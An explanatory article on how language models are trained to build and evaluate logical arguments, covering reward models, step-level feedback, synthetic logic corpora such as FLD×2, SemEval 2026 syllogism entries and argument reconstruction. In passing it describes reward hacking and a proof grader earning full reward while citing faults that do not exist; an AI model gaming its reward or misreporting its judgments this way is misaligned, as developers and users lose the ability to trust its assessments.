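# Training AI systems to follow and evaluate logical arguments: data and feedback requirements

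## The two skills to be trained and the kinds of feedback available

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. To make such a model reason well, developers have to train it both to construct arguments whose conclusions are supported by the information given and to assess other people's arguments, which includes noticing when a conclusion does not follow. Training either skill requires examples and feedback on the model's attempts, and the feedback available depends heavily on the kind of argument. For example, a program can check whether a derivation in formal logic is correct. Fixed rules are not enough to judge whether an objection to utilitarianism is a good one, but people who know the subject can often give useful feedback on it.

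### Validity, soundness and strength

An argument consists of premises and a conclusion, where the premises are statements put forward to support the conclusion. It is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. This argument is valid:

> All birds can fly.
> Penguins are birds.
> Therefore, penguins can fly.

The conclusion is false, but the fault lies in the first premise. If all birds really could fly, penguins would fly too. The next argument is invalid, although every statement in it is true:

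> All dogs are mammals.
> All poodles are mammals.
> Therefore, all poodles are dogs.

Replacing "poodles" with "cats" keeps the premises true but makes the conclusion false. With letters in place of the subject matter, the argument's form is "all A are B, all C are B, therefore all C are A." The substitution shows that premises of this form cannot guarantee the conclusion. This test works because validity depends only on form, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* describes as the dominant view among logicians.

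A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true, so the penguin argument is valid but unsound. The poodle argument is easy to accept as valid because its conclusion is obviously true. Psychologists call this influence of believability on judgments of validity the content effect.

Many arguments outside mathematics aim to show that a conclusion is likely rather than to be valid, as when a doctor concludes from a rash and a fever that a child has measles. The measure of such an argument is its inductive strength, or how much the premises support the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) explains that the conclusion of a valid argument holds in every possible situation where the premises hold, while the conclusion of a strong inductive argument holds in a large share of them.

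In classical logic, an extra premise can never make a valid argument invalid, so new information doesn't change a label of "valid". But one new fact, such as a negative result on the child's blood test, can ruin a strong inductive argument, so a label of "strong" holds only relative to what the rater knew.

### The stages of training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual stages of training, which begin with pretraining. The model processes a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers so that it predicts each next piece of text a little better. The resulting model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions. Asked for the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

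Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. For reasoning, an example might pair a problem with a worked solution. The model is still trained to predict the next piece of text, but developers usually score only its predictions of the solution, so that it learns to produce solutions and not problems. The model learns by imitating good solutions and gets no direct signal about bad ones.

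Preference data supply that signal. A person, or another model, sees two responses to the same prompt and records which is better. Developers then train a reward model, typically a language model modified to output a single number, to give the preferred response the higher score. The standard method borrows a formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. If $r_c$ is the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ the score of the rejected one, then

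$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

and training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the recorded pairs. Equal scores give a probability of one half; a lead of two points gives about 88%. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. For reasoning this is a real limitation. A comparison between two invalid arguments still produces a winner, and nothing in the winner's score need reveal that it is invalid.

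In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward can come from a reward model or from a program that compares the model's final answer with a known correct one, which Lambert and others call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A reward model only approximates the quality its makers care about, so a model trained hard against it may find answers that score well without being better, a problem known as reward hacking. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

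### Why ordinary text is a poor teacher of logic

Models learn some logic from the many arguments in pretraining text. But *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) argues that human writing is a low-quality source of reasoning, since people mostly think by reflex and online debate is full of fallacies (arguments that look legitimate but are not). Fallacies are hard to filter out because many of them resemble legitimate arguments. For example, an attack on someone's character is irrelevant in a dispute about geometry but may be proper when that person is a witness in court.

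Unstated premises cause a different problem. "It's Sunday, so the bank is closed" relies on a premise about opening hours that no writer would bother to state. As written, the sentence has the form "P, so Q", which is invalid. A model trained on thousands of such sentences gets plenty of practice at inferring Q from P when common knowledge supplies the missing premise, but very little at checking whether anything supplies it.

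Worked refutations are probably the scarcest material, because writers mostly present inferences they believe and seldom write out a failed one and mark where it fails. Morishita and colleagues explain why a model needs such cases. Suppose every training example shows C following from the premises "A and B" and "if A and B, then C". Those examples don't rule out concluding C when the first premise is only "A". The model should conclude nothing in that case, and it has to see examples of that response to learn it.

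The same reasoning applies to subject matter. Valid arguments about familiar facts do not show that the rule also works for invented ones. A model could fit all of those examples and still have learned something narrower than the rule, such as producing conclusions that sound true. Morishita and colleagues therefore use a program to generate training problems with arbitrary content.

### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

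Once a model is producing its own reasoning, developers have to decide which part of it to give feedback on. Outcome supervision gives feedback on the final answer only. Process supervision gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. Suppose that 16 of a school's 64 pupils walk to school, the question is what percentage that is, and a model writes:

1. The fraction who walk is 16/64.
2. The digit 6 appears on the top and the bottom, so cancel it, leaving 1/4.
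3. One quarter is 25%, so 25% of the pupils walk.

The answer is right, but cancelling digits is not a rule of arithmetic. It also turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the correct value is 1/3. Under outcome supervision, this solution gets full marks, and reinforcement learning on that reward would make digit-cancelling slightly more likely. Under process supervision, step 1 passes and step 2 fails.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, single out bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, because an answer key can only filter out solutions with wrong answers. Someone has to read the remaining solutions to find the bad reasoning.

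That reader also needs a precise definition of a bad step. In the example, 16/64 does equal 1/4, so a labeller who checks only whether each statement is true may accept step 2. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first step that either stated something incorrect or had to be undone to reach the correct solution. On a literal reading, step 2 might pass that test. It fails more clearly under the scheme in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues. That scheme labels a step positive if it is correct and reasonable, negative if it is incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it is ambiguous, such as a step that is technically valid but subtly misleading.

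The two forms of supervision also differ in cost. When a problem has a known answer, a program can produce outcome labels for almost nothing, while step labels have traditionally required people who understand the material. Step labels carry more information because they show where a solution went wrong. It is less clear how far their benefits extend beyond mathematics, where reasoning comes in fairly distinct steps and errors are fairly unambiguous. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) treats it as an open question whether process supervision in mathematics would help a model find errors in medicine or law.

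### Constructing without assessing

A reward for correct final answers encourages a model to construct solutions, but it doesn't depend on whether the model can recognise a bad step in somebody else's work. The model might still learn to assess solutions as a by-product, because the two abilities support each other. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* that a reasoner who can assess steps can discard bad ones while constructing a solution, and a reasoner who can construct solutions can compare a given one with its own.

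However, comparing answers is also a shortcut. A model asked to assess the solution about the pupils can work out the percentage itself, get 25%, see that the answers match, and approve the solution without detecting the digit-cancelling. The shortcut gives the right verdict whenever the reasoning and the answer are both right or both wrong, so a test made up of such cases will not show whether a model is using it.

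Sun and colleagues suspect that answer-focused training leaves models dependent on this shortcut. They studied models that were already trained and did not compare training methods, so this remains a plausible hypothesis. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) similarly claim in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that training on final answers does not naturally teach a model to verify written proofs, and that models trained this way often accept proofs with obvious flaws.

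Developers who train a model to assess arguments also need to attend to how well it constructs them. *S2J* (2025), which studies models that write out judgments of other models' answers, reports that weak problem-solvers also tend to be weak judges. The ability to solve a problem therefore seems close to a precondition for judging answers to it, but it does not guarantee correct judgment. The paper's ideal is a model that always correctly judges other answers to a problem it can solve, and actual models fall short of this.

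People, by contrast, are thought to be typically better at assessing reasons than at producing them. Sun and colleagues connect this with social life, in which a listener who accepts a misleading argument is harmed by it. A language model faces no penalty for accepting one unless its developers build that penalty into the reward.

### Who can supply the verdict

To build in such a penalty, developers need a source of correct verdicts. For formal logic, that source is a checker, a program such as a solver or proof assistant that decides correctness by fixed rules. A typical label records whether the given facts prove a hypothesis, refute it, or do neither, and it can come with the complete derivation. Such labels take little work to produce and, within their scope, are about as reliable as labels can be.

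A checker tests whether a conclusion follows from the premises, not whether the premises are true. It accepts "p, therefore p", which is formally valid but useless for persuading anyone. It also needs ordinary sentences translated into a language it can read (a formalisation), and the translation may be wrong. A verdict that an English argument is invalid is therefore less secure than it looks. The philosopher Gerald Massey, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argued that finding a valid form can show that an argument is valid, but failing to find one shows little, because a better translation might reveal one.

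A proof in ordinary mathematical prose needs a trained reader to check it, unless it is fully translated into the language of a proof assistant, where a program can check it. Many proof problems have no final answer to compare, so the reader has to judge the whole text, usually with a rubric, a set of written criteria for each score. Shao and colleagues use a rubric with three levels: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal error or a critical gap.

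A bare score of this kind does not record which faults the reader found. This matters when developers use the scores to train a grader, a model that scores written proofs in the reader's place. Shao and colleagues observe that a grader can earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score while citing faults that do not exist.

For contested arguments, such as those in ethics or the philosophy of mind, nobody can settle whether the conclusion is true. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, propose asking experts to rate the argument instead. Their raters read a position and a critique of it, then score the critique on several scales, including how central its target is to the position, how successfully it attacks that target, whether its claims are correct, how clear it is, and how much of it is irrelevant. They also give the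 critique an overall rating.

The force of an objection depends largely on the position it targets. The objection that utilitarianism struggles with infinite amounts of welfare is solid, but it is nearly irrelevant to a position restricted to finite cases. Two experts could agree on this even if they disagreed completely about utilitarianism.

These ratings are designed not to measure whether the conclusion is true. They are also still somewhat subjective, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, and a reader cannot tell from a score between 0 and 1 how much of it reflects the critique and how much reflects the rater. The risk is greater when a fallacy supports something the rater already believes, because people are worse at spotting such fallacies.

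## Generating logic problems with known answers and proofs

Formal logic problems don't need raters, because a program can generate each problem together with its proof and label. The program starts with the proof and builds the problem from it.

### From a proof in symbols to a problem in English

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, describe a generator that works this way and a corpus they made with it, FLD (Formal Logic Deduction). The generator first draws a proof at random. It picks a rule of inference, such as modus ponens, which takes "P" and "if P then Q" and gives "Q". It then picks another rule that can use this conclusion as a premise, and carries on until the proof is as deep as the user wants. It can also pick a premise and add a step that derives it, which makes the proof wider. Suppose it draws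 modus ponens twice and then adds a step that joins two statements with "and". With ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", the proof is:

1. From A and B, infer A ∧ B.
2. From A ∧ B and (A ∧ B) → C, infer C.
3. From C and C → D, infer D.

The premises are the statements that no step derives: A, B, (A ∧ B) → C, and C → D.

Next the generator adds distractors, extra statements that the proof does not use. They resemble the real premises, so a model can't identify the useful ones by their appearance. For (A ∧ B) → C, the generator might shuffle the letters and add (A ∧ D) → B. A later version of the program also adds weakened copies of premises. For C → D, it might add (C ∧ E) → D, which can't be used to derive D unless E is also known.

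The generator then turns each formula into English. It has several templates for each kind of formula, so that "X → Y" may become "If X, then Y", "X leads to Y" or "X results in Y". The templates nest inside one another, which gives a single formula dozens of possible wordings. The letters receive random content from a dictionary. If A to E become an auction, a frost, a parade, a relocation and an eclipse, the finished problem might read:

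> Fact 1: The parade and the eclipse together lead to the relocation.
> Fact 2: The frost occurs.
> Fact 3: If both the auction and the frost take place, then the parade happens.
> Fact 4: The auction and the relocation bring about the frost.
> Fact 5: The parade results in the relocation.
> Fact 6: The auction takes place.
> Hypothesis: The relocation happens.

The proof is also written as text. Facts 6 and 2 show that the auction and the frost both occur, fact 3 then implies that the parade occurs, and fact 5 implies that the relocation occurs. The label is "proved".

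The same proof can supply the other labels. For "disproved", the generator negates the hypothesis, giving "The relocation does not happen". For "unknown", it deletes one or more premises. Without fact 2, a reader knows that the auction takes place but not that the frost does, so they can't infer the parade. Fact 4 can't establish the frost, because it depends on the relocation, which is what has to be proved.

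During training, the model reads the facts and the hypothesis and learns to write the proof steps and the label. As usual in fine-tuning, developers score only this output.

Clark and colleagues built RuleTaker, an earlier corpus, by the opposite procedure. Their program generated random statements, then ran a solver to find what followed from them. This also gives reliable labels, but developers cannot choose which rules of inference the proofs use and have little control over proof depth.

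### What the problems have to contain

In 2024 Morishita and colleagues released a larger corpus, FLD×2, and the design rules behind it. One rule is that the problems' content should be arbitrary, so FLD×2 draws it from a vocabulary of about 100,000 words.

Another rule is to include cases where the conclusion doesn't follow, such as C from "A" and "if A and B, then C". In preliminary experiments, Morishita and colleagues often saw models infer C anyway. The "unknown" problems train directly against this mistake. The weakened distractors make the same mistake possible in problems that do have a proof, since the model has to ignore a premise that is almost strong enough to use.

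Choosing the rules of inference is harder, because there are infinitely many valid ones. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or", "if" and "not", a small set of basic rules is enough to build every valid inference, given enough steps. Morishita and colleagues call these basic rules the axioms. A model that had mastered them would in principle need no other rules, but models have trouble with long proofs, and some everyday inferences take many basic steps. FLD×2 therefore adds common derived rules, such as contraposition, which turns "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P". The remaining design rules are to include proofs of different lengths and to vary the phrasing.

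The table compares the corpora and shows the average accuracy of two of Meta's Llama-3.1 models on nine logic benchmarks after training on each corpus. The models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

| | RuleTaker | FLD | FLD×2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of inference | 2 | 13 | about 50 |
| Vocabulary | up to 100 words | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |
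| Distractors | random formulas | random formulas of similar form | weakened copies of premises |
| Steps per proof | 1 to 5 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 8 |
| 8B logic average (42.8 before training) | 46.8 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| 70B logic average (57.4 before training) | 61.4 | 65.7 | 66.1 |

### What the training achieved

Morishita and colleagues trained each model on 100,000 problems, showing it each problem once. This is a tiny amount of text compared with the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used in its pretraining. All the experiments together took about a week on 128 high-end graphics processors. They then tested the models on 31 benchmarks, excluding the synthetic corpora because a model can do well on those by learning quirks of the generator.

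Training on FLD×2 raised the 70B model's average score in logic by 8.7 points, in mathematics from 60.0 to 63.3, and in programming from 46.2 to 52.4. The model also improved at abduction (guessing the premise that would explain an observation), although the corpus contains only deduction. Its score on one abduction benchmark rose from 84.0 to 95.7. Scores on tests that rely mainly on knowledge hardly changed, as one would expect from training on invented facts.

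The first FLD corpus already produced most of this gain. Going from RuleTaker to FLD added more than 4 points for both the 8B and 70B models, while going from FLD to FLD×2 added 0.6 points for the 8B model and 0.4 for the 70B model.

Morishita and colleagues also trained the 8B model on versions of FLD×2 that each broke one design rule. Without distractors, the logic average fell from 52.2 to 49.9. With only two rules of inference it fell to 50.4, and with only one-step proofs to 51.5. Cutting the vocabulary to 100 words, or allowing one phrasing per formula, left it at 52.2. They call every design rule indispensable because the average over all benchmarks dropped each time, but the logic results support only some of the rules. A hundred words combined at random may be enough to teach a model that content doesn't matter.

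Training on invented facts can also make a model worse. Morishita and colleagues used an optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters) that penalises moving the parameters far from their original values. When they trained the 8B model without this penalty on PARARULE-Plus, another synthetic corpus related to RuleTaker, its overall average fell from 47.9 to 43.5. With the penalty, the average after training on the same corpus was 48.1.

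The detailed scores poorly fit the paper's explanation that unknown facts displaced known ones. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model's score fell only from 65.3 to 64.9. Its mathematics score fell from 39.6 to 29.1, and its score on a set of varied reasoning tasks that asks for step-by-step answers without giving examples fell from 36.5 to 6.3. The model seems to have lost much of its ability to work through an ordinary problem but very little of its knowledge.

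### What newer work adds

The FLD×2 experiments used models from 2024, and later work has found problems with the corpus that its labels don't reveal. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) starts from the fact that a generator has one proof of each problem, but a solver may find another. For example, given the premises A, A → B and B → C, one proof derives B and then C. Another combines the two conditionals into A → C and then applies that to A. Both proofs take two steps but share none, so a model can solve the problem without making the inferences in the generator's proof.

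The audit counted the steps that appear in every possible proof of a problem. FLD×2 problems with a stated depth of five had about two such steps on average. Across all depths, 40% of problems had none, either because the hypothesis was already among the facts or because the premises could be combined in several orders. The count depends on which rules of inference are allowed, and it leaves out the 16% of problems that the audit's rules could not derive. An independent solver's answers matched all 455 labels that the audit checked.

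Varied phrasing can also make problems ambiguous. FLD×2 often writes "everything that is X is Y" as "something that is X is Y", which models tend to read as a claim about one particular thing. When Juran and colleagues changed only that word in 161 problems, accuracy rose from 59% to 66% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 58% to 63% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both gains are of borderline statistical significance, but they suggest that some answers counted as reasoning errors on this corpus come from reasonable interpretations of odd wording.

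Juran and colleagues also wrote a generator that guarantees each problem's stated proof depth. It builds a proof backwards from the conclusion, then removes each step in turn and checks whether the conclusion can still be reached. If it can, the generator rejects the problem and records the shortcut to avoid building it again. Filtering random problems would be wasteful, since only 5% of ordinary 30-step problems in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "if" and "not") need all their planned steps.

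Guaranteeing the depth of problems did not reliably make them better training material for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model fine-tuned to predict labels. The deeper problems at first seemed to help, by 11 points on one test, but most of this gain came from a shortcut. In the deep set, a "not" in the hypothesis was a stronger sign that the answer was "disproved", so the model could guess from that word. After the negations were balanced, fourteen repeated runs showed no reliable difference. This agrees with the FLD×2 experiment, in which one-step proofs did almost as well as longer ones.

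Training only on deep problems hurt performance. The model then answered "unknown" to half of the FLD×2 problems that had a definite answer, although it was as accurate as any other version when it gave a definite answer. Adding short proofs to the training data prevented this. The best results came from mixing problems of different depths and types, and such mixtures beat FLD×2-style data on most tests for Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Nearly all of the advantage came from the mixture rather than from the guarantee on each problem.

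Mixing caused its own errors in cases where nothing follows. Some of the added problems described a small world completely, so that anything not listed was false. After training on them, the model also answered "disproved" on ordinary text where the right answer was "unknown". Hiding some of the facts in those problems, so that some questions had no answer, fixed this. But with every mixture, models still answered "proved" when Juran and colleagues deleted a premise that every proof needs. The training had included negative examples from the start, so including them is evidently not enough to teach a model to check that each premise is there.

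Imitating a correct proof may also matter less than the FLD×2 results suggest. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) had two larger models write solutions to about 17,000 symbolic problems in deduction, induction (continuing a number sequence) and abduction, then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on those solutions. Scores on realistic tasks in ordinary language rose by up to 14.60 points. Training on deduction gave the best averages, though by small margins (70.14 for Qwen3-8B, against 69.49 for induction).

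One of the two teachers, Llama-3.3-70B, solved only 33% of the deduction problems, and Cao and colleagues did not remove its wrong solutions. On the symbolic tasks, its solutions made Qwen3-8B worse in 43 of 48 comparisons, yet they produced the best averages on the realistic tasks. Some of the benefit there probably comes from the general form of a worked solution rather than from correct logic.

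Fine-tuning on logic problems can help or hurt models that already reason fairly well. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) reports that training on generated problems mixing deduction with arithmetic raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on FOLIO, a set of logic questions in natural English, by 10.20 points. But in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), fine-tuning cut Qwen3-4B's score on a set of grid puzzles from 64.70 to 4.12, while reinforcement learning on synthetic logic raised it to 75.10.

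### Separating validity from believability

World knowledge doesn't help a model during training on problems with random vocabulary, but it becomes relevant again when the arguments are about real subjects, and the content effect can return. A 2026 task at SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, required systems to decide whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of whether their conclusions were believable. One training item is an invalid argument with a true conclusion, which goes from "not all canines are fish" and "no fish are mammals" to "every canine is a mammal".

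A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, which relate three terms. Each statement takes one of four forms: all S are P, no S are P, some S are P, or some S are not P. Three statements with four possible forms each give 64 combinations, and the term that the premises share can be placed in four ways, so there are 256 possible syllogisms. Only 24 are valid, and some of those are valid only if we assume, as Aristotle did, that the things mentioned exist.

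The organisers of SemEval 2026 Task 11 supplied 960 English syllogisms for training, of which 240 were valid and believable, 240 valid and unbelievable, 234 invalid and believable, and 246 invalid and unbelievable (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026, *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*). The four groups are nearly equal in size, so a system that simply approves believable conclusions will be right only about half the time.

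The competition measured the content effect (CE) by comparing accuracy across these groups. If $A_{VB}$ is the accuracy on valid, believable arguments, and so on with I for invalid and U for unbelievable, then

$$CE = \frac{|A_{VB}-A_{IB}| + |A_{VU}-A_{IU}| + |A_{VB}-A_{VU}| + |A_{IB}-A_{IU}|}{4}$$

Suppose a system gets 95% of the valid believable arguments right, 90% of the valid unbelievable ones, 80% of the invalid believable ones and 90% of the invalid unbelievable ones. The differences are 15, 0, 5 and 10 points, so its content effect is 7.5. The ranking then used

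$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + CE)}$$

The penalty is severe. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report an entry with 89.06% accuracy and a content effect of 2.89 points. The denominator is 1 + ln(3.89), or about 2.36, and the score is about 37.8. With no content effect it would have been 89.06. (That entry was for a harder version of the task, where the numerator also includes a measure of how well the system picks out relevant premises. This happened to be 89.06 as well.)

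Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, show that much of this penalty can be noise. Imagine a system that is equally accurate on all four groups, so that it has no bias at all. On a finite test its mistakes will still fall unevenly. With true accuracy $a$ and $N$ items in each group, the content effect it should expect to show is roughly

$$200\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{\pi N}}$$

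The test for the basic task had 191 items, or about 48 per group. With so few items, an unbiased system with 98% accuracy would show a content effect of about 2.3 points by chance and lose more than half its score. By the same formula, an unbiased system with 89.06% accuracy would be expected to show about 5 points, so the 2.89 points in the worked case are no evidence of bias. Kartáč and colleagues compared the actual submissions with simulated unbiased systems and found that only four had a content effect too large to be chance.

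The measure also mixes bias from content with bias toward one verdict. Its first two differences compare valid with invalid arguments, so a system that labels arguments invalid too often scores badly even if content doesn't affect its answers. Akinfaderin and Diallo tested a system in which a language model translated each argument into logic and a solver gave the verdict. The system's content effect was 26.28, although believability changed its accuracy by at most 3.4 points. It judged about 98% of invalid arguments correctly but only 52% of valid ones.

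### Perfect scores from synthetic data

Shaikh and colleagues used small text classifiers to reach 100% accuracy and zero content effect on three of the four versions of the task: basic English, English with irrelevant premises added, and a version in twelve languages. Their generator covered all 256 forms of syllogism. It built believable statements from chains of nouns such as car, vehicle and artifact, where each is an example of the next, and unbelievable statements from unrelated nouns. It also produced syllogisms about nonsense words and elaborate rewordings of simple syllogisms. This expanded the 960 original items to 23,524 for the basic task and 388,992 for the multilingual one.

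They also added three terms to the training objective. One penalised uneven confidence across the four groups, another gave more weight to whichever group the model handled worst, and a third encouraged the same answer to plain and elaborate versions of a syllogism. These were unnecessary on the basic task, where ordinary training on the synthetic data also scored 100%. On the multilingual task, ordinary training reached 91.15% accuracy with a content effect of 8.29. The confidence penalty raised accuracy to 98.96%, and adding examples in which overlapping words suggest the wrong answer raised it to 100%.

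The small differences reported in the paper deserve little weight. On the version with irrelevant premises, accuracies of 99.47%, 98.95% and 98.42% correspond to one, two and three mistakes in 190 items. The score makes such gaps look much larger. In the multilingual task, a single mistake in 192 items lowered it from 100 to 58.

The same approach worked less well when the test combined irrelevant premises with twelve languages. Models that worked in the original languages reached at most 88% accuracy. Those trained without the term for consistent answers scored much better after ChatGPT translated the test into English, so much of their difficulty was with language.

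### Programs that read the form

Other entrants used a language model only to prepare the text and a program to judge validity. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite each argument in a standard form such as "All B are A. All C are B. All C are A." A short program then identified which of the 256 forms the argument had and checked whether that form was in a table of valid ones. This method scored 100% in English and, after partial translation into English, in the twelve languages. Gemini alone was right 98.43% of the time in English. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also reached a perfect score with a table of the 24 valid forms.

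Unlike a table, a solver can handle arguments of any form, but it needs an accurate translation into logic. Kartáč and colleagues had Qwen3-4B translate each sentence and passed the result to Prover9, a program that searches for proofs. This got 95.83% right on their own development data, compared with 84.17% when the model judged the arguments directly. When they kept the translation but replaced the prover with the model, accuracy fell to 79.22%. So a model of this size is much better at translating sentences into logic than at working out what follows from them. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which trained small models on a mixture of English and logical notation without a solver, reports the lowest score in the comparison.

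| Entry | How it reaches a verdict | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues | small classifier trained on synthetic data | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Muhamad and colleagues | model rewrites, table of valid forms decides | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Akinfaderin and Diallo | five models vote, solver settles close votes | 94.3% | 2.85 | 41.88 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | model translates, prover decides | 95.29% | 3.21 | 39.08 |
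| *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* | small models trained on English and notation | not given | not given | 27.80 |

All the results are for the basic English task. Akinfaderin and Diallo's results are averages over held-out parts of the 960 training items, and the rest come from the competition's test.

Akinfaderin and Diallo use the solver only when their five models split three to two, because translation errors make it unreliable on its own. One valid argument contains the premise "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which the translating model rendered as "no humans are made of glass". An error like this nearly always makes a valid argument appear invalid, but it seldom makes an invalid one appear valid. A solver's verdict of "valid" is therefore much more trustworthy than a verdict of "invalid", which is Massey's objection about missed translations in practice. For training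 data, it is better to generate English from logic where possible, because the label then does not depend on a translation.

Even the organisers' labels contained mistakes. Kartáč and colleagues examined their system's 21 errors on 500 of the training items and found that the official label was wrong in ten of them. Only two were clear failures of the system, and the other nine involved ambiguities, such as whether "it is not true that any flower is a plant" means that no flowers are plants or only that some are not.

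### From syllogisms to longer arguments

A perfect score on this task shows that a system can recognise which of 256 forms an argument has, regardless of its content and wording. The system can then check validity by looking up the form in a table of the 24 valid ones. No such table can cover arguments of unlimited length, and solving longer problems also requires deciding which premises to combine and in what order.

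On the problems of guaranteed depth from Juran and colleagues, accuracy can fall sharply as the number of necessary steps grows. On its low reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b correctly answered 89% of the problems that had a definite answer and needed one to three steps. It was right on 40% of those with four to seven steps and 10% of those with thirteen or more. A higher reasoning setting raised the last figure only to 13%. When the model was wrong, it usually answered "unknown", and in every error that the researchers traced by hand, the premise it reported as missing was in the text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got all of the same problems right, so the gap between the two models grew from 11 points on the shortest proofs to 90 points on the longest.

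## Turning everyday arguments into training examples

A generated logic problem states every fact that its proof needs. In everyday arguments, people leave premises out, phrase conclusions as questions, and add remarks that support nothing. They also often aim only to show that a conclusion is likely. Before a solver can check such an argument, someone has to rewrite it as explicit premises and a conclusion, with the unstated premises supplied. Philosophers call this argument reconstruction. Take this remark:

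> Who in their right mind would cycle to the station today? The forecast says heavy rain, and you've got your interview.

One full reconstruction is:

> 1. The forecast says it will rain heavily today. (stated)
> 2. If the forecast says it will rain heavily today, it will. (unstated)
> 3. If it rains heavily today, cycling to the station will leave you soaked for your interview. (unstated)
> 4. You have an interview today. (stated)
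> 5. If you have an interview today and cycling to the station will leave you soaked for it, you should not cycle there. (unstated)
>
> Therefore, you should not cycle to the station today.

The opening question expressed the conclusion, and "in their right mind" is gone because it doesn't support that conclusion. The argument is now valid, and it is easier to see where to object. For example, someone with good waterproofs would reject premise 3, which the speaker never stated.

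### The GAAR engine

*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) automated this work for criticisms in peer reviews of AI papers. In its Automatic Argument Reconstruction (AAR) engine, a language model drafts a reconstruction, a solver checks whether it is valid, and a model judges whether it is faithful to the text. A draft that fails either check goes back for revision, for up to ten rounds.

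AAR assumes that every argument is deductive and free of fallacies. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, tried it on a wider range of arguments and found that it recast 80.6% of inductive arguments as deductive ones. They therefore built a more general engine, GAAR, which works in six steps:

1. A model looks for fallacies. A formal fallacy is an error of form, as in "if it's raining, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it's raining". An informal fallacy lies in the content, as when someone generalises from one rude waiter to a whole country. Arguments with formal fallacies should stay invalid, so they skip the solver's test in step 4.
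2. The model writes out the premises and conclusion, following a template for the type of argument: deduction, induction, abduction or analogy. A second version of the engine uses 60 finer types, such as argument from expert opinion.
3. The model translates each statement into first-order logic, with a key to the symbols.
4. A solver tests whether the premises guarantee the conclusion. If they don't, the argument returns to step 2. If they do, the solver deletes any premise that no proof uses.
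5. The model translates the formulas back into English, which makes the connections between the premises plainer.
6. A model judges whether the result is accurate (the premises mean what the author meant), complete (nothing essential is missing) and parsimonious (nothing is unnecessary). If it fails on any of these, it returns to step 2 with an explanation.

Ryu and colleagues illustrate the engine with an argument about abortion. The argument is that we should allow abortion because it prevents the development of a potential human being, as contraception does, and we allow contraception. The first draft relied on the general principle that if two practices both prevent such development and we allow one, we should allow the other. The solver deleted the draft's premise about the morning-after pill.

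The judge rejected this draft because the principle would also cover abstinence, which the author did not have in mind. The judge accepted the second draft, which has two premises: if contraception and abortion both prevent such development, they are relevantly similar, and if they are relevantly similar and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion.

The second draft is closer to the text but harder to test. Forced sterilisation also prevents potential human beings from developing, and allowing contraception is no reason to allow forced sterilisation. This is a good objection to the general principle, but it doesn't apply to premises that mention only contraception and abortion.

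### What a verdict of "valid" is worth

A human expert checked 209 of the engine's translations into logic and found 99.0% correct. They were much better than the translations that caused problems for some SemEval entries, perhaps because step 2 first puts the argument into plain sentences.

An expert also checked 120 of the model's judgments about which of two reconstructions was more faithful, and found 89.2% correct. In step 6, the model instead judges whether a single reconstruction is good enough, so this figure doesn't show how many of the accepted reconstructions misrepresent their source.

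All of GAAR's reconstructions in the main test were valid, compared with 80.8% of those from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, prompted directly at its highest reasoning setting. But GPT-5.2's reconstructions were judged more faithful in 48.8% of comparisons with GAAR's, excluding ties, so GAAR's advantage over this strong model was almost entirely in validity.

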